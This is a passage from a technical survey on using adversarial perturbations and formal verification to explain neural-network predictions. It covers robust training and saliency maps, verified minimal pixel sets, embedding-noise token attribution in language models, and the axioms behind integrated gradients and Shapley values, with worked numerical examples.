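Four networks with the same architecture show how much the training matters. The researchers applied the same explanation method to each at ρ = 0.15:

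| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | What the perturbation looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | Static |
| Adversarial training alone | 87.4% | Faint features, similar for "car" and "cat" |
| Derivative penalty alone | 68.7% | Clear features |
| Both | 68.4% | Clear features |

These descriptions are the researchers' own impressions. The researchers also judged which network gave the most convincing pictures for each of ten target classes, and chose the one trained with both methods for seven of them. They said a study with other viewers would be worthwhile.

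A visible perturbation can reflect features of the original image or mainly those of the target class. When the target was "donut", the attack added a hole to a picture of a sandwich, along an existing wrinkle in the bun. When the target was "horse", it added legs and turned a textured area into a saddle. The hole suggests which part of the sandwich already looked a little like a donut. The legs mainly reflect what the network associates with horses, so they do little to explain why it recognised a sandwich. A larger ρ lets the attack add more features of the target class, whatever the original image contains.

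### Why robust networks have cleaner gradients

For a linear classifier, robustness and the appearance of the gradient are directly related. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* starts from a two-class model with the score w·x and no constant term. The distance from an image x to the decision boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient w. The length of the image is fixed, so training can increase the distance only by turning the gradient towards the image or directly away from it. Take an image with pixel values (3, 4). The distance is 3 if the gradient points along the first pixel, 4 if it points along the second, and 5 if it is proportional to (3, 4). In the last case the gradient map looks exactly like the image.

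The paper calls |w·x| / ‖w‖₂ the alignment. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the margin equals w·x plus a constant β from the network's bias terms. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is therefore at most the alignment plus |β| / ‖w‖₂, so a robust network must have a well-aligned gradient unless |β| is large.

The experiments support this on average. When the researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet network with different strengths of a penalty on the loss gradient, median alignment rose with median robustness. On handwritten digits, median alignment rose and then levelled off. Because they used a gradient penalty instead of adversarial training, their results suggest that cleaner maps come with robustness in general, not only with one training procedure.

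However, alignment measures how closely a map resembles the image, so an exact copy of the image would score highest while revealing nothing about the network. Alignment can also miss useful information. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* points out that black pixels add nothing to w·x, so a map gains no alignment by highlighting the absence of a stroke in a digit, even if the network relies on that absence.

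A separate line of work explains why the maps of adversarially trained networks are also sparse, with most of their weight on few pixels. Most adversarial training uses an ℓ∞ limit, which lets each pixel value change by at most ε. To a linear approximation, the worst perturbation within that limit raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Training on attacked images therefore acts roughly like ordinary training with an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient, which favors sparse gradients.

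An ℓ1 penalty favours sparse gradients. For example, the gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have an ℓ2 length of 5, but their absolute values add up to 5 and 7, so the penalty is lower for the first, which is nonzero at only one pixel. Training with an ℓ2 budget would penalise the two equally.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a precise version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the number of training images and hidden units grow without limit while the training budget and the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrink to zero at the same rate. In this limit, the trained networks approach a classifier f with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, f minimises

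average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α × complexity of f,

where the average is over the data, α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to training budget, and the complexity measures how large the network's weights have to be. With an attack budget in another norm, the dual norm would replace ℓ1; for ℓ2 attacks, it is ℓ2 again.

Because the training budget shrinks to zero in the theorem, the gradient penalty does not reduce accuracy in the limit and only selects among equally good classifiers. Real training, however, uses a fixed budget, deeper networks and finite data. The theorem also covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual method only for particular loss functions, though Lunk and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar results on CIFAR-10 with the standard cross-entropy loss.

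They also tested the prediction on larger networks, with 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and 50 layers on ImageNet. Networks trained with a small ℓ∞ budget were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but their gradients were sparser and had a much lower ℓ1 norm. Larger training budgets made the gradients even sparser and lowered accuracy. Neither ℓ2 adversarial training nor stronger weight decay increased sparsity by the same measure. This supports the theorem's explanation that the sparsity comes from the ℓ∞ norm and not from robustness alone.

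### The training budget and the map's budget

The budget in these results limits the perturbations used in training, so changing it produces a different network. Changing the budget for an attack map affects only the perturbation computed for a finished network. A study of robust networks may use both budgets, and they can differ in size and even in norm. Woods and colleagues, for instance, trained their second network on perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.01 and drew its explanations at 0.15.

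Using the same norm for training and for the map can even undo the benefit. Training with an ℓ∞ budget makes most gradient values small, but few of them exactly zero. An FGSM map, which also has an ℓ∞ budget, would hide this sparse pattern because it keeps only the sign of each value, while an FGM map would preserve it.

A map that stays the same at every drawing budget can still change completely if the network is retrained with a larger training budget. A caption that gives only "ε = 8/255" is therefore ambiguous, because the value could refer to either budget.

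### Smoothing the network's features

Sparse maps can be unstable. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing block. After the first convolutional or residual block, the smoothing block applies a Gaussian blur to each feature map, mixes the blurred maps, and adds the result to the originals. It is part of the network, unlike the blur that software applies to a finished heatmap.

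The datasets are Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (ten easily recognised ImageNet classes). The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 if every pixel has the same value and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all the weight. Relative output stability compares changes in the map with changes in the class scores when the input changes slightly, and lower values are better. Each cell gives the results for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. The last two columns are for plain gradient maps.

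| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Gini index | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| Imagenette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the first two datasets but hardly any sparser on Imagenette. One reason may be the training budget, which was 0.1 for the first two and only 1/255 for Imagenette. Adversarial training also made the maps change less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images, and smoothing reduced the change further.

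Relative output stability got worse with adversarial training on all three datasets. Part of this may come from the measure itself, which divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training makes the scores change less, so the ratio can rise even if the map changes no more than before. Smoothing recovered some of the loss, but only 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary network had the best value on every dataset.

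The researchers also showed gradient maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience. The students rated how much each map made them trust the classification on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with smoothing. In side-by-side comparisons, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary one's.

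People clearly preferred the cleaner maps and put more trust in the networks that produced them, although those networks classified about 80% of test images correctly on these two datasets, compared with about 90% for the ordinary networks. A clean map can therefore make a less accurate classifier look more trustworthy.

### Does a cleaner map explain the right network?

Retraining a network to get a better map is a problem if a hospital or a bank uses the original network, because the map may explain decisions that the original never made. Woods and colleagues report that their ordinary network classified 92.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and their robust one 68.4%, so the two must have given different answers on at least 23.8% of the images. Where they agree, they may still rely on different features.

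The objection doesn't apply if the robust network is also the one in use, but then its users have to accept lower accuracy. A small amount of robustness does not always reduce accuracy. A network that Woods and colleagues trained with a weak derivative penalty reached 92.4%, slightly above the ordinary network, and scored three times as high on their measure of accuracy under attack. The results of Lunk and colleagues for small training budgets also suggest this.

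However, sparser gradients do not guarantee readable pictures. When Woods and colleagues raised the penalty until accuracy fell to 84.5%, many of the perturbations still looked like random noise. A much stronger penalty, which lowered accuracy to 56.5%, produced perturbations that looked like deliberate changes to the object. Later refinements produced clear features at 68% accuracy, still far below that of the ordinary network.

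The penalised attack by Elliott and colleagues avoids the problem by leaving the classifier unchanged. They presented it as a complement to robust training, because it stops the attack from exploiting the network's fragility but does not remove that fragility. Their deletion results also support the cleaner map as an explanation of that classifier, since removing its highest-ranked pixels lowered the class probability faster than removing those ranked highest by the ordinary attack map.

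The deletion test replaces pixels with grey, a much larger change than an attack makes, so a map scores well if it shows what the network uses when whole parts of the image disappear. The penalty suppresses amplified background directions, but these are real properties of the network, and an attacker can exploit them. The penalised map is better for finding which object features support a decision, but the scattered map is needed to check how a tiny change could overturn it.

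## Which methods make the size of the perturbation part of the explanation?

Normalising a heatmap hides the size of the perturbation. Some methods make the size part of the explanation by fixing it in advance, then finding which pixels must keep their original values so that no perturbation of that size to the other pixels can change the prediction. They produce a set of pixels instead of a heatmap, and the set is designed to change with the size.

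### A worked example

Suppose the three-pixel image has a margin of 0.9, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most r (an ℓ∞ limit). The margin is linear in the pixels, with slopes of size 4, 2 and 1, so changing them can reduce it by at most 4r, 2r and r respectively. The prediction stays the same if these maximum reductions, added up over the pixels that are free to change, total less than 0.9.

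At r = 0.1 the three pixels together can take off only 0.7, so no pixel needs to be fixed. At r = 0.2 they can take off 1.4, which is enough to change the prediction. Fixing pixel 1 leaves a possible loss of 0.6, and fixing pixels 2 and 3 leaves 0.8, so either choice protects the prediction. Fixing only pixel 2 or only pixel 3 is not enough. At r = 0.4 pixel 1 alone can take off 1.6, so it has to be fixed. Pixel 2 or pixel 3 must be fixed too, because together they can take off 1.2.

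The table gives the answer for every r, ignoring limits on pixel values. Each set is minimal, so freeing any pixel in it could change the prediction.

| Largest change per pixel, r | Minimal sets of pixels to fix |
|---|---|
| below 0.129 | none needed |
| 0.129 to 0.15 | {1} or {2} or {3} |
| 0.15 to 0.18 | {1} or {2} |
| 0.18 to 0.225 | {1} or {2, 3} |
| 0.225 to 0.3 | {1} |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | {1, 2} or {1, 3} |
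| 0.45 to 0.9 | {1, 2} |
| above 0.9 | {1, 2, 3} |

The normalised ℓ2 map of this image is (1, −0.5, 0.25) at every perturbation size. Unlike a set of pixels, the map ranks them. But it is the same whether no perturbation of the given size can change the prediction or every pixel has to be held fixed to preserve it.

### The duality with adversarial examples

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a prediction, whatever values the other features take. A counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees a different prediction. The paper proves that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise some input could contain both sets of values, and the model would have to give it two different predictions.

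A complete list of counterexamples therefore determines all the explanations, and vice versa. One can also use the list to find the nearest adversarial example, by taking the counterexample closest to the input and changing only the values it specifies.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on black-and-white images with a network that distinguished 5s from 6s, letting only a small patch of pixels vary. For one image of a 5 with a 20-pixel patch, they found 20 explanations of one pixel each and a single counterexample, which turned the whole patch white. Keeping any one pixel fixed was enough to preserve the prediction, so an attacker had to change all 20.

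These explanations have no ε, since a free pixel may take any value at all. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, added one. A set X is a distance-restricted explanation of the prediction for x if

every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in X gets the same prediction as x,

and no smaller set inside X has this property. *VeriX* (2022) uses a similar definition and traces the idea of bounding the perturbation to earlier work on language models.

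The duality holds separately at each ε. In the three-pixel image at r = 0.2, an attacker can change the prediction by perturbing pixels 1 and 2, or pixels 1 and 3. An explanation has to include at least one pixel from each pair, so the minimal explanations are {1} and {2, 3}. At r = 0.4, perturbing pixel 1 alone is enough, as is perturbing pixels 2 and 3 together, so the minimal explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

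Huang and Marques-Silva proved that a set of pixels that can change the prediction at one ε can also do so at any larger ε. Their further remark that the number of explanations never falls as ε grows does not follow. In the table, the number goes from three to one, then up to two, and back to one. But the size of the smallest explanation cannot fall as ε grows, because a set of pixels that protects the prediction from large perturbations also protects it from small ones.

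### Finding a set

The standard algorithm needs a verifier, a program that can prove that no allowed change to the input alters the prediction. The algorithm starts with every pixel fixed and frees them one at a time. If the verifier finds an adversarial example, the algorithm fixes that pixel again. Otherwise the pixel stays free. This takes one query per pixel. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) points out that explaining a prediction is therefore about as hard as deciding robustness once for each pixel.

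The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the pixels. At r = 0.2, if it tries pixel 1 first, it can free that pixel because 0.8 is below 0.9, but it then has to keep pixels 2 and 3 fixed. If it tries pixel 3 and then pixel 2, it can free both, and only pixel 1 stays fixed. Both sets of fixed pixels are minimal, although the first has two pixels and the second has one.

Testing each pixel separately and freeing every one that passes would avoid the problem of order, but it is unsafe. Pixels 1 and 2 both pass at r = 0.2, yet together they can reduce the margin by 1.2.

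Finding the smallest set is much harder than finding a minimal one. For general networks the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so under standard assumptions the worst case needs exponentially many verifier queries, each itself hard. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proved that the problem is just as hard for networks that add up separate functions of small groups of features. If each function takes only one feature, as in the three-pixel image, the number of queries grows only linearly.

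They also found a tractable case, in which the interacting features form small separate groups, and used it to measure how much the order in which features are freed increases the size of the set. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the smallest sets contained 19.7% of the features on average when each feature could change by 0.1. Freeing features in a predetermined order left 31.5% of them fixed, while choosing the order by sensitivity left 23.7%. A sensitivity ranking can therefore help find a small set, even though it cannot prove that the set is sufficient.

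### How large a network can be

According to Huang and Marques-Silva, formal explanations without a distance limit had been feasible for networks with about 20 ReLU units. With a limit, they explained aircraft collision-avoidance networks that had 300 units but only five input features. If the verifier did not finish a query within 80 minutes, their algorithm kept the feature fixed, so the final set of fixed features was still sufficient but possibly larger than necessary. Explanations took longer at the larger of their two distances because there were more inputs to check.

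For images, which have far more features, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact verification with linear bounds that are quick to compute. For each rival class, the bounds give a worst-case lead over the predicted class and a largest possible contribution from each pixel. The method adds up these contributions, much like the sums in the three-pixel example, and frees as many pixels as the margin allows. It then tightens the bounds by restricting how many further pixels may change at once, and tries to free more.

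On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, the exact method VeriX+ fixed 338 features on average and took 185 seconds, while FAME fixed 322 and took about 7 seconds. VeriX+ guarantees a minimal set, meaning that no feature can be removed from it, but not the smallest possible set. FAME can therefore return a smaller set, even though it doesn't guarantee minimality.

Results on a compact residual network for CIFAR-10, with five convolutional and two linear layers, show the current limit of these methods. At ε = 2/255, exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed between five and six of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of only 241 for the complete procedure. Its last stage can only free more pixels, so the two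 averages presumably cover different images. About three quarters of each image stayed fixed on average, going by the lower figure. A reader can learn little about which features the network uses from a set that large, even though it is a proof about the network.

They also state that explanation size is inversely related to ε. By the definition, however, the smallest set grows with ε, and looser bounds at a larger ε would add still more fixed pixels.

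Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, reach deeper networks by fixing some of the internal neurons as active or inactive, as they are for the original image. This makes the reasoning easier but may cover fewer inputs. If it fixes every neuron, only a single linear region is left. Their explanations can also be relations between pixels. For the three-pixel image, with changes a, b and c, such an explanation could be

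4a − 2b + c < 0.9,

which describes every change that leaves the prediction alone, large or small. For real networks, Kolárik and colleagues say that these formulas remain large and complex, and they rely on other tools to make them readable.

### Asking what may change

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a tool that starts from a dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 kph limit. ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly they push the image towards the dangerous class. It then looks for the longest run of features from the top of the ranking that can change by ε without the dangerous class's score reaching that of the original class. A binary search keeps the number of verifier calls close to the logarithm of the number of features.

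For the three-pixel image at r = 0.2, ViTaX would highlight pixel 1 because it can change safely alone but not together with pixel 2. The earlier method may also highlight pixel 1 at this size, because fixing it protects the prediction. The two pictures would then be identical but mean opposite things, so the caption has to state what the highlighting means. At r = 0.25, ViTaX would highlight nothing, because pixel 1 can now take off 1.0 and is no longer safe to change, even alone, although pixels 2 and 3 could still change together.

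The guarantee covers only the chosen target class, because the verified condition compares the original class with that target alone. A third class could still score higher than both, although Wang and colleagues describe the guarantee as showing that the original classification persists.

### Attacks and verified bounds

When verification is too slow, an attack can estimate how much the image must change. Greedy-AS, a method by Hsieh and colleagues, looks for the pixels that give the closest adversarial example when only those pixels may change. The method measures the perturbation size, so the user doesn't choose it. In the three-pixel image, the required r is 0.225 for pixel 1, 0.45 for pixel 2 and 0.9 for pixel 3, so Greedy-AS would pick pixel 1 first. Adding pixel 2 lowers the distance to 0.15, and then adding pixel 3 lowers it to 0.129. All of these distances also appear as boundaries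 in the table.

On a real network, Greedy-AS estimates the distances with PGD, which can miss a perturbation that changes the prediction even when one exists within the budget. In the ReLU example from the discussion of linear regions, the loss rose by 2a + b + 3 max(0, b − 0.05), and an attack taking small steps missed the best perturbation. Suppose the prediction changes once the loss has risen by 0.2. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.08, the attack raises the loss by 0.179 and fails, but the best perturbation raises it by 0.208 and succeeds. A user who trusted the attack would wrongly conclude that changing both pixels within this budget can't change the prediction.

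Verified bounds, by contrast, can overestimate how much the loss can rise. In the same example, the linear part can rise by at most 0.179 and the ReLU part by at most 0.09, which gives a bound of 0.269. The true maximum is lower because no single perturbation achieves both maxima. If the prediction changed only when the loss rose by 0.25, no allowed perturbation could change it, but this bound would be too loose to prove that.

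FAME uses both adversarial attacks and a verifier. A successful attack shows that a pixel has to stay fixed, given the pixels already freed, but only a verifier can show that a pixel may be freed.

EVA, a 2023 method, replaces the attack with verified bounds but still produces a heatmap. It first computes the adversarial overlap, which is the largest lead that any rival class can gain over the predicted class within the permitted region. It then repeats the calculation with a pixel or group of pixels fixed:

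score of u = overlap with everything free − overlap with u fixed.

For the three-pixel image at r = 0.2, the overlap is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. Fixing pixel 1 lowers it to −0.3, so pixel 1 scores 0.8. Pixels 2 and 3 score 0.4 and 0.2. The negative overlap proves that fixing pixel 1 is enough, but the score does not show this. At r = 0.4 all three scores double, and the normalised heatmap is still (1, 0.5, 0.25). In a linear model, then, EVA's normalised map does not depend on r, and neither does the gradient map, although EVA uses r to calculate its scores.

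The scores are also less certain than the bounds. If the bound on the first overlap is 0.3 too high and the bound with pixel 3 fixed is 0.1 too high, pixel 3 scores 0.4 instead of 0.2. Boumazouza and colleagues object that methods such as EVA, which combine formal and statistical techniques, often lose the mathematical properties of a formal explanation.

In tests by its developers on MNIST, EVA took 1.3 seconds to produce 100 explanations, while Greedy-AS took 335 seconds. EVA also had a better deletion score, 0.089 compared with 0.260 for Greedy-AS (lower is better). But Greedy-AS did better on the quantity it is designed to minimise, the distance to the nearest adversarial example when only the top-ranked pixels may change.

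### Noise in a language model's embeddings

Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, but a language model first converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers can change by any amount. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, use this to score the tokens of a prompt:

1. Draw a random noise vector and add it to one token's embedding. Use a binary search to find the largest multiple of the noise that leaves the model's next token unchanged.
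2. Do the same for every other token, and keep the smallest of these multiples.
3. Add that amount of noise to each token in turn. The token's score is the resulting drop in the probability of the original next token.

Every token in the prompt gets noise with the same multiple, the one that the most fragile token tolerates, which makes the drops comparable. For example, if three tokens tolerate multiples of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, all three get noise with a multiple of 0.3.

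Size matters a great deal. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues measured faithfulness by randomly masking parts of the embeddings in proportion to the attribution scores, and compared the results with those of random scores on a logarithmic scale. The smallest multiple worked best. Giving each token the largest tolerable noise averaged only 1.17 across six models, while dividing the noise by its expected ℓ2 length averaged 1.72. On prompts about known facts, their method, Noiser, averaged 1.81, and the best of nine other methods averaged 0.59. Part of this lead may come from the test, since masking parts of an embedding is a kind of noise.

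The tolerances do not guarantee robustness, because they are measured with random noise. If an embedding has 1,000 numbers, a random direction typically changes a linear margin only about a thirtieth as fast as the worst direction, and half of all random directions increase the margin. The researchers averaged over ten noise vectors, which makes the scores steadier but does not find the worst case.

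Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, use an attack instead. Let H be the embeddings of the question and the model's answer, and F(H) the sum of the log-probabilities of all tokens in the answer. They take one step that makes the whole answer less likely,

Ĥ = H − α sign(∇F(H)),

and score each token of the answer by how much less likely it has become:

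score of token t = log p(t | H) − log p(t | Ĥ).

The step is the same as in FGSM, so a heatmap of the perturbation would be uniform and useless. Wen and colleagues instead measure how the perturbation affects the output. They score the tokens that the model wrote, so the scores show which parts of an answer are fragile, but not which words of the question caused them.

In one puzzle about football players who swap positions, a model wrongly wrote that Claire was now "left midfielder". A small random perturbation, the paper's other variant, lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised that of "right", the correct word, from 0.222 to 0.295. The probability of "At", the first word of a later sentence, fell only from 0.252 to 0.248. It was low to begin with because the sentence could start in several ways. The log-probability dropped by 0.105 for "left" and by 0.016 for "At".

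Wen and colleagues then tested whether the scores identify the first wrong step in 300 faulty answers. On mathematics problems with a Llama model, flagging the top 10% caught the first wrong step in 45% of answers with the adversarial perturbation and 40% with random noise, compared with 27% for the best existing method. The five-point gap between adversarial and random perturbations is within the sampling error of nearly six points, but the adversarial perturbation did better in all six combinations of model and task.

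These scores are proportional to the step size α only to first order, so changing α can change how tokens rank. Suppose one token's log-probability falls by 2α + 10α² and another's by 2.5α. At α = 0.01 the drops are 0.021 and 0.025, so the second token looks more fragile. At α = 0.1 they are 0.30 and 0.25, so the first token looks more fragile. Wen and colleagues min-max normalised the scores in the figure that shows the puzzle. This removes a common scale factor but cannot undo a change in the ranking, so a reader still needs to know α.

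## Does a perturbation obey the rules that attribution theory sets?

The perturbation from a one-step ℓ2 attack obeys two of the five rules that researchers most often use to justify attribution methods. It breaks the other three partly because an attribution measures what each pixel contributed to the output, while an attack map shows what a change to the pixel would do. Even methods that obey all five rules can be unreliable, doing no better than guessing on some questions that can be answered correctly with a plain gradient.

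### What makes a method theoretically grounded

An attribution method turns a single output into a score for every pixel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that this is one equation with many unknowns, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Experiments cannot easily show which set is right. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, could not think of a test that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the network or from the side effects of altering the image. They instead wrote down rules that a good method should obey and looked for one that does. A method counts as theoretically grounded if someone has proved that it obeys such rules, and the case is stronger if no other method of its kind does.

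Shapley values are the older of the two main examples. Let v(S) be the network's output when only the features in the set S are present and all others have their baseline values. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. This is an average. Switch the features on one at a time in a random order, record how much the output changes when feature i comes on, and average over all orders.

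Integrated gradients moves all features together, in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose f = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1. Shapley values give each feature ½, because whichever feature is switched on second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. They preferred integrated gradients for images mainly because it needs less computation. It takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, whereas Shapley values need 10,000 evaluations of the network for a single random order of the features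 in a 100 by 100 image.

The table lists the five rules and compares integrated gradients with a plain gradient and with an FGM perturbation.

| Rule | What it requires | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | FGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) | Yes | No | No |
| Sensitivity | If x and x′ differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature's score is not zero | Yes | No | No |
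| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | The scores for af₁ + bf₂ are a times those for f₁ plus b times those for f₂ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for integrated gradients and the plain gradient agree with Sarpong and Commey, who compared the main attribution methods on nine rules. The FGM entries follow from its formula. Shapley values also obey all five rules. Another rule, symmetry, requires equal scores for interchangeable features with equal values. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always obeys it. Shapley values average over many paths, so the proof does not rule them out.

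### The attack map, rule by rule

At ε = 0.1, the FGM changes to the three-pixel image add up to 0.065, while the margin falls by 0.458. These numbers need not match, because the first measures brightness and the second measures a difference between scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving meaning to an attribution's size and sign. If a method is complete, a score of 0.3 means that the feature contributes 0.3 to the output difference, whereas a value of 0.3 in an attack map only measures a change in the pixel's brightness.

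Integrated gradients also loses part of this meaning when its heatmap is normalised, because the heatmap then shows each feature's share of the output difference but not the size of that difference.

Squared gradients come closer to completeness. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) shows that they divide among the pixels the fall in the output over a tiny step down the gradient. For the three-pixel image, a step of 0.001 times the gradient lowers the margin by 0.001 × (16 + 4 + 1) = 0.021. The squares account for all of that drop, but not for the other 0.399 of the 0.42 margin.

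Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated the sensitivity rule with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat beyond that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so FGSM changes nothing, FGM has no defined direction, and extra steps from the same point don't help. With a baseline of 0, half of the integrated gradients path lies on the slope, so x gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole difference in output between the baseline and the input. A perturbation long enough to reach the slope would also change the output, but an attack that follows gradients cannot find it from a flat region.

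*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that linearity matters when several models vote, because it makes the group's attribution scores the weighted sum of the members' scores. Suppose two networks have the gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1), and a third network averages their outputs. At ε = 1, FGM gives (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. These average to (0.5, 0.5), but FGM gives (0.995, 0.0995) for the third. FGM breaks linearity because it divides by the gradient's length, which discards how strongly each network reacts. A minimum-norm attack also breaks linearity. Doubling all class scores does not move the decision boundary, so the perturbation stays the same, but linearity would require it to double.

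FGM obeys the dummy rule because a pixel that the network ignores has a gradient of zero everywhere. PGD obeys it too if it starts from the original image. With a random start, an ignored pixel keeps whatever random change it received, and the size of that change averages half of ε. Attacks through a generative model can also break the rule. If the generator always changes pixels 1 and 2 by the same amount and the classifier depends only on pixel 1, both pixels are equally bright in the map.

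Gradients depend only on the function that a network computes, so FGM, PGD and DeepFool are implementation invariant. The attack by Elliott and colleagues isn't, because it penalises changes to the internal activations. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 3 doesn't change the network's output. In the earlier two-pixel example of this attack, the background pixel disturbed the activations three times as much as the object pixel, and the map was (1, 0.2). If the background pixel's disturbance passes through a single ReLU unit, rescaling that unit makes the two disturbances equal and changes the map to (1, 1).

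### Contribution and sensitivity to change

For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give feature i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). An FGM map gives wᵢ, up to a common factor. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call scores of the first kind global attributions and scores of the second kind local ones. Their example is a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

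C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂.

Suppose the investor puts 100,000 euros into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, and the baseline is to invest nothing. The contributions are 105,000 and 10,000, so integrated gradients ranks the first far above the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an attack map ranks the second higher. Both rankings are correct, because integrated gradients ranks the investments by how much of the total return they produce and the attack map ranks them by how much an extra euro would add.

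In a nonlinear model, integrated gradients and the gradient can rank features in opposite orders even if all features have the same value. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Suppose a second feature contributes 0.1x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients then gives (0.993, 0.1) and the gradient is (0.034, 0.1). After normalising, the maps are (1, 0.10) and (0.34, 1). The first feature accounts for most of the output's rise from the baseline, but a small change to it at the input would barely change the output.

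In photographs, a gradient map can highlight the wrong object. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a picture in which yellow flowers hide part of a rooster. The map can highlight the flowers, even though they aren't evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and raise its score. Similarly, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a car detector's gradients show what would make an image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car.

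A saliency map cannot both stay the same throughout a linear region and have scores that add up to the output difference. Within such a region, the gradient of a ReLU network's output is the same for every image, but the output changes from image to image, so scores that add up to the output difference must change too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved a more general version, in which completeness only requires that the output can be recovered from the map and the image. They explain that a linear function of D features has D weights and a constant, one more number than a map of D pixels can hold. One-step ℓ2 maps of the margin copy the gradient, so they are the same at every budget and cannot be complete.

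Srinivas and Fleuret avoided the conflict by also scoring the network's bias terms, the constants that each unit adds. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, the input scores 0 and the outer constant scores 1. The scores are complete and still match the local gradient, but a heatmap of the input can no longer represent them exactly because some belong to the bias terms.

### How arbitrary the baseline is

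Integrated gradients and Shapley values depend on the baseline, which the user chooses. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (½, ½). From (1, 0) it gives (0, 1), because only the second feature changes along the path. In a linear model, a black pixel with a weight of 4 scores 0 against a black baseline, −2 against mid-grey and −4 against white. Sarpong and Commey also report that moving from a zero baseline to the average input can reverse the sign of most features' scores.

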